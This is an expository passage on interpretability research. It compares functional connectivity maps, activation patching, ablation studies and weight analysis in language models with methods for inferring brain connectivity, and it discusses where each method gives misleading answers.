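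Single units are also often the wrong things to connect, because one unit can take part in several unrelated computations and one concept can be spread over many units. Many researchers therefore study learned features, which are directions in activation space that respond to something recognisable. Two features usually interact through many neurons, each with its own threshold, so no single weight gives the strength of their interaction. Attention complicates this further, because a head computes how strongly one token influences another separately for each prompt.

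### What carries over from brains, and what does not

Common input is at least as big a problem in a language model as in a brain, because every unit responds to the same prompt. Suppose units U and U′ in one layer are both active on French text and inactive otherwise, and unit V in the next layer gets input only from U′. Then U and V are perfectly correlated, although the weight between them is zero.

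In a simulated brain circuit, one could eventually tell from the private noise in U and U′ which of them drives V. A forward pass (one run of an artificial network from input to output) normally has no noise, so all the variation comes from the input. If a linear network spreads 50 independent inputs over 1,000 units, the units can vary in at most 50 independent ways. Their covariance matrix therefore has rank at most 50 and no inverse, so partial correlations can't be computed from it without extra assumptions. Nonlinear units can vary in more ways, but those that respond to the same property of the prompt remain highly correlated.

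The main difference from the simulated circuits is that a forward pass has no feedback. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the series I + W + W² + … has only as many terms as the network has layers. Activity cannot sustain itself the way bumps do in a ring network. A language model does read its own output when it writes the next token, but that happens in a new forward pass. The known order of the layers also gives the direction of every connection. Researchers can record every unit, although those who record only one layer leave the others hidden.

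Large shared signals can arise without feedback. If a unit sums 100 units that carry the same signal plus independent variation, the signal grows a hundredfold and the independent part only about tenfold. In the three-neuron example of model mismatch, the false connection grew with the size of the shared fluctuation, so a false connection could appear here too.

Mismatch arises when researchers study a substitute for the network. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. It traces how features in this replacement model influence one another on a given prompt. A substitute can match the original's output through a different computation, as the accurate forecasting programs for the simulated zebrafish did.

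Software based on this work, *circuit-tracer*, includes error nodes in its graphs to represent what the substitute fails to reproduce. These nodes keep the unexplained part from turning into false links between features. But their contents remain unexplained, and a large error node may hide part of the mechanism. Users can also set features to chosen values and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

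### Functional connectivity maps of artificial networks

Several groups have borrowed the functional connectivity map directly from brain imaging. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) describes the usual method, in which researchers run a dataset through a trained network, record each unit's activation on every example, and compute the Pearson correlation between the activations of every pair of units. Many of these maps use the absolute value of the correlation, so they don't distinguish units that rise together from units that move in opposite directions.

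Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, computed such a map after every round of training an image classifier and ended training when the map stopped changing much. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) uses similar maps to set a network's learning rate.

Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Structure Function Search*, used them for pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller. They measured cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract each unit's average. They chose which units to remove based on how much each contributed to the map of the output layer. After they removed 70 percent of an image classifier's parameters, retraining only the output layer restored the classifier's accuracy.

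*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treated each entry of a language model's hidden state as a neuron and each text as a recording of 256 to 1,024 time steps, one per token. It computed the correlations between neurons within one layer and trained a simple model to predict from them how well the language model had predicted the text. For GPT-2, a small language model, the correlations explained 85 percent of the variation in how well it predicted the text, compared with 40 percent for the activations themselves. The strongest 1 percent of correlations alone explained more than 60 percent.

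This is a strong result about prediction, but the map does not show the network's wiring. Entries of the hidden state in the same layer have no weights between them, so every correlation between them comes from earlier layers or the prompt. If the links were scored as connections, all of them would be false positives.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the map by intervention. They identified hubs, the neurons with the strongest links overall, and set the top 1 percent in a middle layer to zero in five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 45 to 70 percent. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, and disabling the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20 percent, but less than disabling the hubs did. They interpret this as causal evidence that the models use their topology. It is good evidence that the hubs matter but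 weak evidence about the links. Later layers all take the hidden state as input, so zeroing an important entry would do damage whether or not its correlations reflected any influence.

Intervening on other groups of neurons can have small effects. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that masking one functional network of 37 neurons in GPT-2 reduced the model's accuracy at classifying news articles from 86.1 to 85.4 percent.

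In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) mapped attention heads across all layers by linking those whose activations varied together across questions. Models with a more "small-world" map, in which heads form tight clusters with short routes between them, did better on reasoning tests. The researchers also measured each head's importance from gradients, which show how much the model's error would change if the head's output were scaled slightly. In one model, 89 percent of the most important quarter of heads concentrated their links in few clusters, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Pruning that spared such heads gave up to 20 percent lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than competing methods. The links have no direction, although the order of the layers would have given one for most pairs.

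| Work | What the map connects | Test of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Neurons or filters in image classifiers | Accuracy when the map decides when to stop training |
| Illeperuma and colleagues | Output units | Accuracy after pruning |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hidden-state entries in one layer | Prediction of perplexity, and accuracy without the hubs |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads in all layers | Gradients, and perplexity after pruning |

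All of these tests concern whole units or whole networks. No project appears to have compared its map with the weights link by link, or to have changed one unit and checked whether the units linked to it responded.

### Activation patching

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue that correlational analysis alone can't establish that a representation causes behaviour. They describe activation patching, which replaces one activation with the value it had on a different input, as the counterpart of optogenetics for artificial networks.

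Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used it to find the attention heads that retrieve a website's IP address from a prompt:

1. Run the model on a prompt that contains a record of the website and asks for its IP address. Note the log-probability of the correct answer.
2. Run it on a control prompt that contains the same record but asks for the website's category. Save the output of one head at the last token.
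3. Run the first prompt again, but replace that head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual. The drop in the log-probability measures how necessary the head is.
4. Do the reverse, putting the head's output from the first prompt into the control prompt. If the IP address becomes more likely, the head's output is sufficient to push the model towards it.

A researcher who patches an activation chooses its exact value, and any other change in the run results from the patch. The forward pass has no noise, so one run per prompt is enough to measure the patch's effect, whereas measuring a single response in a noisy circuit can take hundreds of trials. Researchers still average over many prompts because the effect can differ between them.

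A patch, like stimulation of a neuron, measures the total effect along all paths. Suppose A excites C directly with weight 1 and also excites B with weight 1, and B inhibits C with weight −0.8. With A at 1, B is at 1 and C is at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Setting A to zero also sets B to zero, so C falls by only 0.2, and a researcher could easily conclude that A hardly affects C despite the direct weight of 1.

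The researcher can isolate the direct effect by setting A to zero and holding B at its old value of 1. C then falls from 0.2 to −0.8, a change of 1, which is the weight from A to C. Holding every other unit fixed is practically impossible in tissue but simple in software. For a linear network, this method gives the same answer as inverting the full response matrix.

Several methods use this idea to isolate single connections. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) replaces what one component sends to another with its value on a corrupted input. It removes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a threshold, then moves on to the next. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all the replacements from gradients, which is much faster but approximate. Both methods measure the change at the model's output, so they isolate the step from sender to receiver but include the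 effects of every path from the receiver to the output.

The inhibition through B in the example resembles what happens in real models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate after a researcher removes (ablates) an important one. When four language models were asked whether statements were true, one or two neurons in each carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. The paper then examines components in later layers that promote or suppress words for true and false. Of the 81 that these neurons could reach, 68 responded reliably to changes in them, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' signal.

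The opposition was already there before the intervention. It shrank in proportion to the core's signal, just as B stops inhibiting C when A is silent, so no mechanism for detecting the damage was needed. In such cases, ablation understates the removed component's direct contribution.

The size of a measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Ahmad and colleagues expressed every replacement on one scale, where +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite version of the statement, and 0 is halfway between. Zero activation and the neuron's average activation each fell at a different point on this scale for each prompt, so ablating the same neuron in different ways can produce different effects. Between −1 and +1, a straight line predicted the responses to held-out values fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91). Below −1, the responses levelled off.

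### When correlation and intervention disagree

Kadir and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evidence. They used interventions to select one to nine heads in each of five language models, then ranked the heads' individual output dimensions, which they call neurons. They ranked the neurons once by how much ablating each one lowered the log-probability of the right answer, and once by information gain, which is how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for a network record.

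The table shows whether the same neuron came top in both rankings, and how well the neuron ranked first by ablation recognised such prompts, measured by ROC area. The new data come from another source and are a different kind of record.

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | ROC area, original data | ROC area, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.67 | 0.42 |
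| Qwen3.5-9B | Different head | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.97 | 0.46 |

The rankings agreed in one of the five models. In Qwen3-8B only one head was left to choose from, so the rankings had to agree on the head. Detectors that used the whole heads instead of one neuron had an ROC area of at least 0.97 on the new data in every model, so the signal was not confined to the neuron that either ranking picked.

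The interventional and correlational rankings measure different things, so this doesn't show that the first is right and the second wrong. A neuron can carry information about the prompt that the model never uses. Ablating neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that matter, because if two carry the same signal, removing either may do nothing. Two interventional searches for heads gave different results. One ablated heads singly, and the other built up a group whose joint removal did the most damage. Removing either list of heads did about the same damage, but the lists shared only three to five of the first one's 20 heads.

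Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested methods for finding causal structure on a synthetic network whose critical, redundant and cooperating parts were known by design. Weight size, gradients and single ablations could each identify the critical units, so that part of the test could not separate the methods. Finding redundancy required intervening on pairs of units. As the number of tested pairs rose from 4 to 56, the error in predicting the effects of untried interventions fell from 0.034 to 0.015. The method never reliably found synergy, where units matter only in combination. Testing every pair also takes a lot of computation in large networks, since the 5,120 entries in one hidden state of Qwen2.5-14B make about 13 million pairs.

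### Influence defined by changing the input

Setting a unit to zero can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, tried to avoid this by gradually changing the network's input until the unit fell silent, while the other units responded to the changed input. If another unit's activation changes enough, the method draws a link from the suppressed unit to it.

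Bleher applied this method to small networks with hand-written weights. One has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of four units. The first hidden layer detects the signs of x and y, and the second combines these signals to identify the quadrant. For each quadrant, the method found ten links, of which only four followed a direct connection. Two ran between units in the same layer, and four ran backwards from the second hidden layer to the first.

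The backward links appear because the method silences a unit by changing the input. To silence the unit for the quadrant where x and y are both positive, it moves the input towards the edge of that quadrant. This also weakens the detectors for positive x or positive y, although the second layer has no connection back to them. The change affects both layers, so the experiment again has the problem of common input. The links can help describe which units represent the same property of the input, but they don't show that one unit acts on another.

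The links that did follow direct connections agreed fairly well with methods that test connections one by one. Bleher compared them with ACDC and three gradient-based methods on eight sets of inputs, and in 26 of the 32 comparisons the other method kept all of these links. Networks with random weights, included as a control, sometimes produced diagrams as large as those of trained networks, so the size of a diagram is not evidence that training created its structure.

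### Why weights can mislead too

Weights are also hard to interpret, because a network can represent many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. One feature then has a small weight onto another merely because their directions are not quite perpendicular. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, as opposed to its behaviour on one example.

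Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√5,120, or 0.014, in magnitude. If a million earlier features could influence one later feature, about 2,700 of them would have a weight above 0.042 in magnitude by chance. A useful connection of 0.04 could not be distinguished from these by size alone. This is the same problem as finding rare synapses among many unconnected pairs, except that here the false connections are exact values in the network's own weights.

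The chance weights do less harm than you would expect from how many there are. If only 100 of the million features are active on a prompt, their accidental contributions partly cancel and add up to about 0.14, which a threshold could remove. Training can also reduce harmful overlaps between features, so real features are not random directions. But in trained transformers, helpful and harmful weights occur at all sizes, so keeping only the largest weights would miss some important connections and include some harmful ones.

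An attribution graph, the kind of diagram that *Circuit Tracing* produces, reduces the problem by including only features that are active on a single prompt, which leaves out weights from silent features. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying such graphs. But each graph describes only its own prompt, just as the effective weights V of a neural circuit describe only its current state. To learn which connections matter in general, researchers would have to combine graphs from many prompts, and the result would depend on which prompts they chose.

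### Tests against known weights

No published study appears to have scored correlation, Granger causality, GLMs or any similar estimator against the known weights of a large trained network. The closest studies use small networks or test something else.

*Sequencing the Neurome* (2024) recovered the weights of a network with about 100,000 weights, with a largest error of 0.004 percent. But the method used 3.3 million chosen inputs and the network's outputs, without recording its internal activations. It also assumed that the weights had stayed close to their starting values during training.

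*Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) tests related methods that train neural networks to infer a causal graph from data. The graphs were known but did not describe the inside of a network. The methods could not reliably tell real links from absent ones, even in small graphs with fairly large samples, and more data or larger models hardly helped. Performance depended on how strongly the data reflected the links, a property called faithfulness. Faithfulness is weak when two paths nearly cancel, as the paths from A to C do in the example above. The opposing components that Ahmad and colleagues found may therefore make language models a hard case.

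Ahmad and colleagues compared weights with interventions in large models. For each later component, they measured how closely the direction it reads from aligned with the direction the core neuron writes to. This alignment predicted the size of the component's measured response fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. It did not show whether the component opposed or supported the core, and it left out indirect routes.

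The missing test would be easy to run on two neighbouring layers of an ordinary network, but it would need a different ground truth from the one used for brain circuits. In most artificial networks every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the estimator would have to recover the strength and sign of V on a stated set of inputs, rather than which connections exist. A network with random weights would be a sensible control, and so would a second set of inputs, like the new pattern of motion in the zebrafish test.
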